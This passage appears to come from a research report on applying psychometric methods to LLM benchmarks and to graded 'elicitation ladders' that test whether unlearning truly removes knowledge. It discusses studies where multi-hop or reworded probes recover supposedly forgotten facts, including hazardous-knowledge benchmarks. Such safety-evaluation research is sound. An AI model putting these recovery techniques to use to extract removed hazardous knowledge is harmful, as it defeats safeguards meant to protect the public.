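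Estimating an item's difficulty precisely takes many respondents. In *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which uses the Rasch model, a typical item had answers from 2,155 students, and the standard errors of the difficulties averaged 0.061. Even if a tester knew every respondent's ability exactly, the standard error could not be smaller than 2 ÷ √n, where n is the number of respondents. With 20 respondents, that minimum is 0.45, almost half the distance on the Rasch scale between a 73% and a 50% chance of success. Testing 20 unlearned models would therefore give only a rough estimate of each rung's difficulty.

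Anchors also need to measure the same ability as the other items, and their difficulty must not change after unlearning. It's hard to see which questions would meet both conditions. Questions on an unrelated subject could show that the model can still read and answer, but not how much it knows about the forgotten subject. Questions on the forgotten subject might have become harder, which is the possibility the anchors were supposed to rule out.

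### Items that are harder for one group

Testers can check whether an anchor has moved by looking for differential item functioning (DIF). The most common method, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, sorts respondents by total score and compares two groups' odds of passing the item at each score. Suppose that among people who score 15 out of 20, 60% of one group and 50% of the other pass the item. The odds are 1.5 and 1, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. The procedure pools these ratios across all scores. If an item favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability, the effects can cancel in the pooled figure, so analysts look separately for this non-uniform DIF.

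The method uses total scores to match people of equal ability, which works only if the test measures one trait. *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations*, which compared English and Spanish speakers, therefore checked for a single dominant trait before looking for differential item functioning (DIF). Finding DIF does not prove that a question is unfair, so someone still has to read the question and work out why the groups differ.

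A more serious limitation is that a DIF analysis detects items that have moved relative to the rest, but not a shift that all the items share. Suppose every question on a test becomes one unit harder for one group. In the Rasch formula, θ − (β + 1) equals (θ − 1) − β, so the answers are exactly those of a group whose ability has fallen by one unit. The procedure would match that group's members with weaker members of the other group, and no item would stand out. If unlearning made every question about a subject harder to answer by the same amount while leaving the knowledge in place, an analysis of those questions alone would find no DIF.

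### Predicting difficulty from an item's features

A different approach is to work out how hard an item should be before anyone answers it. Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, published in 1973, keeps the Rasch formula but builds each difficulty from the mental operations the item requires. In the notation of *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, it is:

βᵢ = qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + … + qᵢₚηₚ + c

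Here βᵢ is the difficulty of item i, ηⱼ is the difficulty that operation j adds, p is the number of operations, and c is a constant that sets the zero of the scale. The weight qᵢⱼ is usually the number of times item i requires operation j. If finding a rule adds 0.8 and carrying a digit adds 0.3, a problem that requires finding the rule and carrying twice is 1.4 units harder than one that requires neither. Researchers choose the weights from a theory of the task and then estimate the values of η from the answers.

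The model could in principle separate the difficulty due to a question's form from the difficulty due to its subject, but in practice features explain only some of the difficulty. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* predicted the difficulty of 55 number-series problems from five operations. The predictions correlated substantially with difficulties from the ordinary Rasch model. However, adding an error term, which lets items with the same features differ in difficulty, significantly improved the fit and left only four of the five operations significant. The problems were computer-generated with a few known rules, so they should be close to the best case for predicting difficulty from features.

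Ordinary reading questions are less regular. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) cites a study of a reading test for teachers in which four kinds of feature accounted for about 65% of the variation in difficulty. One was how much knowledge the question demanded, so the 65% does not measure how much of the difficulty came from wording and structure. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) have since applied a version of the model with an error term to language models.

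Fischer's model also assumes that each operation adds the same difficulty for every respondent. A long sentence may barely slow a fluent reader but stop a beginner entirely, and the model would represent both effects with one average. The effect of rewording a question depends on the unlearning method, so a correction that suited one group of unlearned models might be wrong for another.

### Factor analysis and parallel analysis

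Anchoring, DIF analysis and Fischer's model all treat θ as a single number. The oldest way to check this is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could account for the correlations among items. Ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong answers depend partly on pass rates, which is why van Schuur's perfect scale appeared to measure two things. Many analysts therefore use tetrachoric correlations. These analysts assume that each answer depends on a continuous, normally distributed variable and is correct when that variable exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two such variables that would reproduce the observed counts of right and wrong answers.

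The correction works only if normality is a reasonable assumption, and guessing can make it unreasonable. It also works poorly when hardly anyone falls into one of the four cells of the cross-table for a pair of items. The estimates for different pairs can then contradict each other. For example, if one variable correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, those two must correlate at 0.62 or more, but separate estimates can fall outside such limits. *An Assessment of Stout's Index of Essential Unidimensionality* (Hattie, Krakowski and colleagues, 1996) reports simulations in which 13% of the tetrachoric matrices failed the mathematical condition that rules out such contradictions.

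This is a problem for ladders, because a perfect Guttman scale has an empty cell for every pair of items. The more closely a ladder fits the cumulative pattern, the less its tetrachoric correlations can be trusted. Even one extreme item may cause trouble. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Turkish Version of the Induction Compliance Checklist*, almost all the children fell into the same category on one item, which made the correlation matrix unusable in several runs. The researchers kept a one-factor model partly because the checklist's original theory called for one.

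After computing the correlations between items, the analyst has to decide how many factors are real. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the items' variation it accounts for, with each item contributing 1 to the total. Even unrelated items produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data. Analysts can generate this data by shuffling each item's answers among the respondents, which *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* does 100 times. Shuffling preserves each item's pass rate but removes any relation between the items.

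*Psychometric properties of the Italian Place Standard Tool for Children* gives a clear case, a questionnaire with 14 items.

| Factor | Eigenvalue in the children's answers | 95th percentile in random data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.37 | 1.88 |
| Second | 1.46 | 1.64 |

Only the first factor is larger than chance would produce, so the analysis supports one dimension. The older rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 would have given three.

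Parallel analysis can also miss a dimension. According to *Searching for G*, which examines the dimensions of a reasoning test, the version based on principal components tends to find one component when there are several highly correlated factors. The paper also reports difficulties with samples below 500 and with items that 80–90% of people answer correctly. According to *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, parallel analysis performs very badly when the items depend only weakly on their common factors. Highly correlated factors are a particular concern with language models, since a more capable model is likely both to know more and to follow difficult prompts better.

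### Stout's test

William Stout designed a test that does not assume any particular shape for the item curves. It looks for a single *dominant* trait and tolerates minor ones. Hattie and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The analyst picks a group of items that seem to measure the same thing, either by reading them or by factor analysis.
2. A second group, similar to the first in difficulty and content, serves to correct for statistical bias.
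3. The remaining items sort respondents into groups with similar scores.
4. Within each group, the analyst compares the actual variance of scores on the first set of items with the variance those scores would have if the answers were independent.

If one trait explains the responses, people with similar scores should have about the same ability, and the two variances should nearly match. A larger actual variance means that the chosen items still vary together, presumably because they share a second trait. Summing and correcting the differences gives a statistic, T, that approximately follows a standard normal distribution when there is one dominant trait.

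Stout (1987), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Assessing Latent Trait Unidimensionality*, ran 6,300 simulated trials based on widely used standardized tests. When unidimensionality was false, the procedure rejected it in an average of 81 out of 100 cases. Hattie and colleagues found that the rejection rate depends on how the traits combine. In a compensatory test, strength in one trait makes up for weakness in another. In a partially compensatory test, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each trait, so someone with a 90% chance on one trait and a 10% chance on the other succeeds only 9% of the time. With 1,000 simulated respondents, Stout's statistic T averaged 4.29 for compensatory data but only 0.50 for partially compensatory data, far too low to signal a second trait. With three partially compensatory traits, the procedure rejected unidimensionality at most 20% of the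 time.

An elicitation probe probably resembles the partially compensatory case. To answer a question in a difficult format, a model needs both the fact and the ability to handle the format, and skill with formats cannot make up for a missing fact. Stout's test would therefore be weakest against the mixture that a tester most needs to detect.

The test also needs more data than most ladders provide. Hattie and colleagues cite simulations in which it worked best with more than 25 items and more than 500 respondents. *A DIMTEST diminuendo*, a critique named after Stout's computer program, calls the procedure "severely flawed" and objects to how it divides the items. Van Abswoude and colleagues found that the test's results did not always match the true number of traits in their simulations. In several conditions, methods using the correlation between items that remains at a given ability recovered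 the simulated traits better than a program that selects items by their H. This is another reason not to treat a high H as proof of a single trait.

### Yen's Q3

Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, from 1984, examines pairs of items, whereas Stout's test evaluates the whole set at once. The analyst fits an item response model and calculates a residual for each answer, which is the actual result minus the predicted chance of success. A respondent with a 73% chance has a residual of 0.27 after passing and −0.73 after failing. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all respondents. A high value means the two items share something beyond the trait that all the items measure.

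A shared second trait is only one possible cause of dependence between answers. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) gives the example of a questionnaire that asks whether people can walk one mile and whether they can walk several. Anyone who can walk several miles can walk one, so one answer constrains the other. Questions that ask the same thing in different words are also dependent, so a ladder that tests a model on the same fact in several wordings has this problem by design. Ignoring the dependence makes a test look more reliable than it is, because near-copies of a question count as independent evidence.

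Researchers have not agreed on the value at which Q3 becomes a cause for concern. Christensen and colleagues list published studies that used cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They simulated data without any local dependence under 204 combinations of conditions and found that the largest Q3 values produced by chance varied with the number of respondents, items and answer categories. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model in each new study to see how large Q3 could get by chance.

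Q3 is especially hard to interpret for short tests. The residuals come from the same answers used to estimate the respondent's ability, so they add up to roughly zero and tend to correlate negatively. With k items the average correlation is about −1 ÷ (k − 1), or −0.33 for a ladder of four rungs, so even a value near zero might be a sign of dependence. Q3 can also miss something that all the items share equally, because the model will absorb it into θ.

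### One trait, but which one?

Passing all of these tests would not establish which trait a ladder measures, and neither does a perfect Guttman order. Hattie and colleagues make this point about Stout's procedure and warn that it may find only a "bloated specific", the psychologist Raymond Cattell's term for a factor that arises because several items are slight variants of each other. Such a factor might reflect a quirk of one question more than knowledge of a subject.

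Removing items that fit badly can make a test a worse measure of its target attribute. *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2023) describes the usual practice of replacing items that deviate from the target attribute or splitting the set into parts that are easier to interpret. But fit statistics identify items that deviate from the *majority*. If eight out of ten probes mainly tested whether a model could follow complicated instructions, and two tested whether it knew any virology, the two virology probes would fit badly.

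One dimension can also be a fixed mixture of two traits. For example, the word problems on an arithmetic test might all depend equally on reading and arithmetic, with strength in one making up for weakness in the other. Each pupil's chance of success then depends only on the sum of the two abilities, so the answers fit a one-dimensional model exactly and leave no residual correlation for Stout's test or Q3 to detect. Yet a strong reader who is poor at arithmetic can get the same scores as a weak reader who is good at it. Similarly, if every rung of a ladder depended on the same mixture of knowledge and skill with prompts, a model that had lost some of the knowledge could get the same results as one that had lost some of the skill.

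## Whether AI test items form a single scale

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark question as an item. Most find that one general ability accounts for most of the differences between models. This seems encouraging for an elicitation ladder, which also needs to measure a single trait, but no one had tried to remove a capability from the models in these studies.

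### Correlations between whole benchmarks

The simplest evidence comes from correlations between total scores on different tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies. One covered 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56. In the other, Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, but they also needed a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

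In later studies, a single factor explained even more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, and the second explained 7%. Yet the same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, so neither the 90% nor the 0.04 deserves much weight.

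These percentages also depend on how widely the models vary. Among children aged five to fifteen, the older ones would do better at reading, arithmetic and the high jump, so a factor analysis would find one strong factor. A sample that runs from tiny models to very large ones may produce one strong factor for a similar reason.

### Using a single trait to find flawed questions

Total scores cannot show whether individual questions form a scale. Three studies analyze individual questions, and all three assume a dominant trait in order to find faulty ones, such as those with a wrong answer key.

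Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, support the assumption by hypothesising that language models' shared training objective, predicting the next piece of internet text, dominates their performance on very different tests. If so, a model that passes one sound question should be more likely to pass any other. For each pair of questions, they use isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing function of one result that best predicts the other. They then calculate the share of variance it explains and attach a minus sign if the two results are negatively related. With right-or-wrong answers, this share is the square of the ordinary correlation. A question's score is the average of these signed values over all its pairs, and a low score marks the question as suspect.

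Hardy and colleagues tried this on three AI benchmarks in which reviewers had already identified the flawed questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, and five other MMLU subjects. They also used two tests taken by people, one with 31 items and 7,780 respondents, the other with 20 items and 106 respondents. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen flawed question looks more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

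| Statistic | High-school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic measure | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Discrimination in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |

The new measure has only a small advantage over ordinary correlation on the AI benchmarks, and it does slightly worse on the five MMLU subjects. Its best result is on the human tests, but the larger of these contained only one flawed question. In a harder trial, the researchers repeatedly drew 50 models and 200 questions at random and compared more than 100 statistics. The new measure had the best average rank, about 13, compared with about 35 for Loevinger's H calculated for each item.

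Hardy and colleagues check the one-trait assumption using the five MMLU subjects, which range from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. They report no separate test of dimensionality. Good detection across such different subjects is evidence against strongly separate abilities, because if the abilities were that separate, the method would flag many sound questions, as they acknowledge. It is much weaker evidence against two or three closely related abilities, because a question with the wrong answer key would stand out whether the questions measured one ability or a few related ones.

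Truong and colleagues show why in their mathematics. They begin with the Rasch model, under which no two questions can be negatively correlated, and then allow several traits. The covariance of questions j and k then has approximately the same sign as

λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

where λⱼ lists how strongly question j depends on each trait and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the traits. If the traits are positively correlated and no question depends negatively on any of them, the result is still positive. A coding question and a history question could share no trait at all and still correlate, because models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. A test on which every pair of questions correlates positively may therefore have one trait or many.

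Truong and colleagues use three statistics to find suspect questions, and they list the assumptions and known weaknesses of each.

| Statistic | Assumptions | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions | One trait; questions work alike for all models; normally distributed underlying variables | A high average can hide several traits |
| Item scalability, a standardised relative of H | One trait; curves that never fall; local independence | Depends on how difficulties are spread |
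| Correlation with the total score | One trait; curves that never fall; local independence | Can look substantial even when subgroups respond to different kinds of item |

The method was applied to nine benchmarks, each with 252 to 5,693 questions and answers from 40 to 91 models. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspect questions in each benchmark and found faults in up to 84% of them. Many of the faults were unrelated to the ability the test was meant to measure. Of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the automatic grader, which in one case accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after an earlier team revised the questions. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

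Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the largest question set of the three studies, with 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and 114 models. Their four-parameter model adds a floor to each question's curve, because even weak models can guess correctly, and a ceiling, because even the strongest models may miss the official answer. They fitted each question once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong. GPT-5.4, using the verdicts of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspect questions had wrong labels.

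Land and Bikel removed questions that nearly every model answered alike or that had no usable majority answer, which left 19,164. For 16,300 of these (85%), models' success on the question correlated at more than 0.2 with their accuracy on the rest of the same subset. This is some evidence that most of the questions follow a common order, at least loosely. But Land and Bikel used only those 16,300 to estimate the models' abilities, and this selection makes the scale look more coherent.

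Specialised models fitted a single scale less well. The sample included six reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. These were better at judging which of several replies people would prefer, and worse on factual questions, than their overall ability predicted. They typically deviated from the prediction by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability among all the models. Land and Bikel accept that a single ability may be too strong an assumption for such models.

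### Subjects and model families on MMLU

Paquin and Jain tested the single-ability assumption by fitting the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models (ones that anybody can download) on all 14,042 MMLU questions. They then fitted a version that gave each language model two abilities, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for everything else. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but the two-ability version predicted held-out answers better than the single-ability version.

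Paquin and Jain conclude that the two parts of MMLU do not measure one interchangeable ability. This is strictly correct, but adding a second ability improves predictions very little, and a single score would describe most models almost as well. The second ability raised the total log-likelihood of 703,696 held-back answers by 243.6, which increases the average probability assigned to each actual answer by about 0.035%.

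They also asked whether questions are hard for the same reasons in both parts. Nine features of a question's wording, such as the depth of its grammar and the density of names, predicted 7.3% of the variation in difficulty among STEM questions and 3.6% among the others. Even a neural text encoder that read the whole question and its answer options predicted only 12.7% across the full test. These results are discouraging for Fischer's model, which requires working out a probe's difficulty from its text.

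Paquin and Jain found only marginal evidence of an overall difference between STEM questions and the rest in how wording relates to difficulty (p = 0.060). This analysis treated the 57 subjects as the independent units because questions on the same subject often share a source and a style. The difference had seemed sharp when they treated all questions as independent. In the analysis by subject, only the effect of name density still differed clearly, with a higher density of names making STEM questions harder and having no measurable effect on the rest.

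The clearest evidence against a common scale comes from the differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, which compared three model families with the 319 Llama models, matching models by overall ability.

| Model family | Share of questions with more than negligible DIF |
|---|---|
| Yi | 30.2% |
| Mixtral | 42.9% |
| Solar | 44.9% |

A third or more of the questions may be noticeably easier or harder for another model family than for Llama models, even when the two have equal overall ability.

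These results are compatible with a correlation of 0.965. Over thousands of questions, those that favour a model family and those that disadvantage it largely cancel out, so total scores can rank models consistently even when individual questions do not. An elicitation ladder has too few rungs to rely on this averaging.

### Counting independent signals

Instead of asking whether there is one trait or more than one, Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many independent directions of variation a benchmark contains. Their measure, effective dimensionality (ED), is

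ED = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variance along each principal component. If one component has all the variance, ED is 1, and if two have half each, it is 2. With shares of 90% and 10%, it is 1.22, so a minor second component barely registers.

Sha and Zhao calculated ED for 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. Because right-or-wrong data inflate ED, Sha and Zhao also give rough estimates corrected with tetrachoric correlations.

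| Benchmark | Models | Scores or questions | ED | Corrected ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (general ability) | 4,576 | 6 | 1.7 | about 1 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 109 | 1,000 | 1.5 | about 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47 | 12,257 | 6.8 | about 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 134 | 500 | 7.9 | about 4 |
| BigCodeBench (practical coding) | 153 | 1,140 | 28.9 | about 16 |

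The number of categories in a benchmark poorly predicted its number of dimensions. BFCL has 20 categories, but its results vary almost entirely along one direction, whereas BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, and the highest ED of all. BigCodeBench's ED is probably too high even after correction. When Sha and Zhao shuffled the results, only eight components of the real data exceeded what chance would produce. When they split the models into random halves, only the first component recurred reliably, and the second recurred marginally.

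One general ability explains much of the difference between ordinary models, especially in averaged scores, but individual questions fit this pattern less well. For MMLU-Pro, ED is 6.8 when calculated from separate questions and only 1.1 from the averages of its 14 subjects. Analyzing only the subject averages would have missed most of the variation between questions, which matters here because a ladder is closer to a set of questions than to a set of averages.

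ED also changes with the choice of models. Among all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlate at about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, they correlate at −0.64. Depending on the sample, a researcher might conclude that the two tests share an ability or that models trade one off against the other. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size between the two samples, though the correlation within the subset stays negative after controlling for size.

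### Too few test-takers, and too closely related

Tests for humans often have thousands of independent respondents. Truong and colleagues point out that benchmark studies often use fewer than 100 models, many of which share training data and designs. In their GSM8K experiments, they detected flawed questions more accurately as they added models and as they included more developers, larger models and newer releases. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, though two of their own nine benchmarks had only about 40 models.

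A larger sample does not necessarily solve the problem. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, and these come from 50 combinations of family and size. Many are small modifications of the same few originals. Land and Bikel tried to prevent this by excluding pairs of models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, but they still say the effective number of independent models is below 114.

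Similarities between related models can make results look more general than they are. Paquin and Jain split their models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulty of every question separately in each group. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992, but a random split puts closely related models in both groups. When they instead compared 99 older models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, with 606 newer ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, the correlation was only 0.832, because some questions had become relatively easier and others relatively harder. The correlation of 0.992 shows that the estimates are precise for this collection of models, while 0.832 is a better guide to how well they would carry over to a new kind of model.

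Relatedness among models can also produce dimensions that reflect ancestry more than ability. On SWE-bench Verified, Sha and Zhao's second component distinguished a randomly chosen pre-2025 system from a randomly chosen later one 97% of the time. They interpret the component as a change in how the systems search through a program's files. This is plausible, but any other change between the two generations would produce the same split. In BigCodeBench, one of the minor components separated Llama models from GPT-4-class models.

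The studies are not fully independent either. Hardy and colleagues took their AI data from the same public leaderboard as Truong and colleagues and reused some of the earlier paper's labels of flawed questions. Two of the three researchers on the Hardy paper had also worked on the earlier one. The agreement between the two papers is therefore closer to agreement between two analyses of the same evidence than to a replication.

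Collections of unlearned models would be at least as closely related. A typical experiment applies several methods to one or two base models, so the resulting models differ mainly in the method used. Twenty such models may provide little more information about a general order of rungs than a handful of unrelated ones.

### Why a general ability would not make residual knowledge one trait

Even if better samples confirmed a single general ability in ordinary models, it would describe only how those models differ from each other. Models with more parameters and training data tend to improve at many things together, so their scores correlate. Unlearning is meant to break that pattern by lowering one kind of knowledge and leaving everything else in place. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores rise together among schoolchildren of different ages, but a brain injury can take away a child's ability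 to read without affecting arithmetic.

In Paquin and Jain's results, with both abilities on a standard scale, the gap between a model's STEM ability and its other ability had a standard deviation of only 0.19. A procedure that lowered one ability by one unit and left the other unchanged would put the model more than five standard deviations from the usual pattern. Ordinary training can also produce a large gap: Qwen2-72B, which they class as a reasoning-tuned model, had one of 0.88 in favour of STEM. Successful unlearning should produce a larger one. RMU, for example, sharply lowered Yi-34B's score on hazardous biology but barely changed its MMLU score.

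Sha and Zhao similarly point out that two test questions whose results correlate strongly may not be redundant. They may measure the same ability, or they may measure different abilities that current models happen to have in similar amounts. No analysis of those models can distinguish the two cases, but an intervention that changes one ability without changing the other can. Unlearning aims to be such an intervention.

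Another difference is that a benchmark varies the questions but keeps the technique much the same, while a ladder varies the technique used to elicit the same knowledge. A common factor across benchmark questions shows that models good at some questions tend to be good at others. A ladder requires something else, that its techniques have a fixed order. None of the benchmark studies varied the technique, so they provide no evidence about that order. Such evidence could come only from recovery results on unlearned models.

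Strong general ability might make graded probes harder to interpret, because more capable models can pass more of them simply by following difficult prompts better. If testers applied the same unlearning method to ten base models, from weak to strong, they might mistake this ability for residual knowledge and conclude that unlearning had been shallower in the stronger models.

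## Graded question sets given to unlearned models

Several unlearning benchmarks sort their tests into levels, which makes them the closest published equivalent to an elicitation ladder. Most of their designers chose the order in advance, based on a theory of what makes a question hard. The published scores of unlearned models often did not follow that order.

### From filling a blank to answering a question

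Later researchers often compare their results with *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024). They chose 200 famous people as targets and had GPT-4 write probes from the targets' Wikipedia pages. The first level has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank probes, the second has 2,879 questions that paraphrase or restructure facts, and the third is adversarial. Jin and colleagues say that the blanks test memory and the questions test the use of knowledge, which they assume is a higher-level ability.

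They scored answers by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order. For LLaMA3 8B, the scores (as percentages) were:

| Treatment | Fill-in-the-blank | Question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 9.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 12.4 |
| Training to reply "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 59.3 |
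| Steering the hidden states | 29.8 | 33.6 | −3.8 |

The original model did somewhat better on fill-in-the-blank sentences than on questions. After "I do not know" training, the gap grew to 59 points, probably because that training used questions, so the model learned to decline questions but kept completing sentences. Steering the hidden states made questions easier than blanks. A model that fills in the blanks but fails the questions has therefore most likely had "I do not know" training, regardless of how much it still knows.

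RWKU also shows why testers should check probes against the model they are going to unlearn. Jin and colleagues kept only probes that LLaMA3 8B could answer, then gave the same probes to a smaller model, Phi-3. Before any unlearning, Phi-3 scored 47.1 on the blanks and 47.4 on the questions, so the two levels were about equally hard for it. After gradient ascent it scored 17.8 and 14.3. Someone who saw only the later scores would overestimate how much unlearning had removed, because Phi-3 already lacked much of the tested knowledge.

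### Questions that need more than one fact

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, avoid this problem by taking the facts from the model itself. Before unlearning, they ask the model about a person and break its replies into simple facts, such as that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*. They then ask about the people and things in those facts, choosing fewer at each step, and join the facts into a graph. A single-hop question uses one link in the graph ("Who wrote *The Shining*?"), a two-hop question uses two ("Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?"), and a three-hop question uses three. They put a question to the unlearned model only if the original model answered it correctly.

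For the original models, more hops made a question harder. After unlearning, the order reversed. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B on people from RWKU:

| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average after unlearning, 12 methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Share of original accuracy that remained | 20% | 28% | 40% |

The reversal occurs across many methods. Shah and colleagues tested the 12 methods in four settings, three with different models on RWKU's people and one on TOFU's fictitious authors. Accuracy rose with each added hop in 46 of the 48 cases. Both exceptions were on TOFU, with versions of a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers. The 48 cases are far from independent, since they share models and questions, but the direction is still hard to attribute to chance. A difference of a few points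 for a single method means little, because each score rests on about 100 questions per type and each run removed only 1% of the targets.

For a ladder, the change in the order of difficulty matters more than the size of the scores. If items have an invariant order, meaning the same order of difficulty at every level of the trait, their average difficulty follows that order in any group of respondents. If all three kinds of question measured one trait in an invariant order, and unlearning only lowered the models' position on it, three-hop questions would have stayed the hardest. They became the easiest, so unlearning must have done something other than move the models down a single scale.

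It is less clear what unlearning did instead. One possible explanation, from Shah and colleagues, is that it disrupts the middle layers, where the model usually finds the answer to a direct question, but leaves intact some of the layers that a two-hop question relies on. Another possibility is that longer questions contain more clues. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related facts can allow a model to infer a fact that seems to be gone, and a three-hop question points to several related facts. A retain model would help to separate recall from inference by showing how many three-hop questions a model can answer without ever having learned the target. The published multi-hop scores, even those on TOFU, compare the unlearned models only with the original.

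Despite the reversal, the framework ranked the methods much as RWKU does. Its average score over the three levels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with RWKU's overall score. Graded questions can therefore give a usable comparison of methods even when the level at which a model succeeds has no stable meaning.

The framework also depends on the model being able to generate text freely about the target. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this works for Stephen King but poorly for the expert knowledge in WMDP, where models often give inconsistent answers. Testers therefore have difficulty getting the material they need to build probes for hazardous knowledge.

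### What a check against the original model guarantees

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses the same kind of check. It takes facts from two public databases, Wikidata and ConceptNet, and tests each with direct, paraphrased, reversed, two-hop and three-hop questions, keeping only those that the original models answered correctly. It treats the multi-hop questions as a test for deeper leakage but pools the two-hop and three-hop results, so readers can't check the order of those two levels from the scores.

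Their measure of success is one minus ROUGE-L recall, so a score of 1 means the answer contains none of the correct words. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B already scored 0.582 on the multi-hop questions and 0.253 on the direct ones, so the measure counts some knowledge as forgotten even in an untouched model. Gradient ascent raised the multi-hop score to 0.778, but unlearning can account for only about 0.2 of that.

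The check should have prevented this, since it was supposed to remove every question that the original model could not answer. But it used its own standard prompt, and a model may well answer a question correctly there and miss it in the main test. Shah and colleagues' figures show a similar discrepancy, with the original model scoring 84.1% on three-hop questions when a strict filter should leave it with 100% at every level.

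A single correct answer guarantees little, partly because the model may have guessed. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. The filter keeps the 70 questions the model answered correctly. If the tester then rewords them so that the model has to guess afresh, it will get about 62.5 right, or 89%, even without any unlearning. The filter also can't show that a question *requires* the target fact. Hard questions probably pass the filter by a narrower margin than easy ones, so general damage to the model should make it get the hard ones wrong first. That bias works against the reversal that Shah and colleagues found, which makes their result more convincing.

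GONE gives further evidence that the order of probes depends on how the developers changed the model. Here are ROUGE-L recall scores for Llama 3 8B, where a higher score means the model's output contained more of the answer. WISE is a technique for editing individual facts in a model.

| | Direct question | Reversed question | Multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
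| After NPO | 0.365 | 0.791 | 0.594 |
| After WISE | 0.676 | 0.555 | 0.771 |

Of the three question types, reversed questions drew out the most knowledge after NPO and the least after WISE, so no single ranking fits both rows. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar mix of rephrased, renamed, reversed and one-hop questions but treats them as different kinds of test without ranking them, which is the safer choice given these results. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), also concludes that the choice of recovery test affects the outcomes researchers report.

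Dahal and colleagues nevertheless use a single number to tell shallow unlearning from deep, the fall in average recall over the paraphrased, reversed and multi-hop questions. Recall fell by 0.18 with NPO and by 0.52 with NEDS, their own method, and they conclude that NEDS removed the knowledge rather than hiding it. A fall in scores on more kinds of question cannot establish that, because suppression can cover several kinds of question at once. Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with removal. On direct questions, NEDS left Llama 3 generating answers with none of the correct words, but the average probability it assigned to the correct answer fell only from 0.943 to 0.786.

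### Grading the help instead of the question

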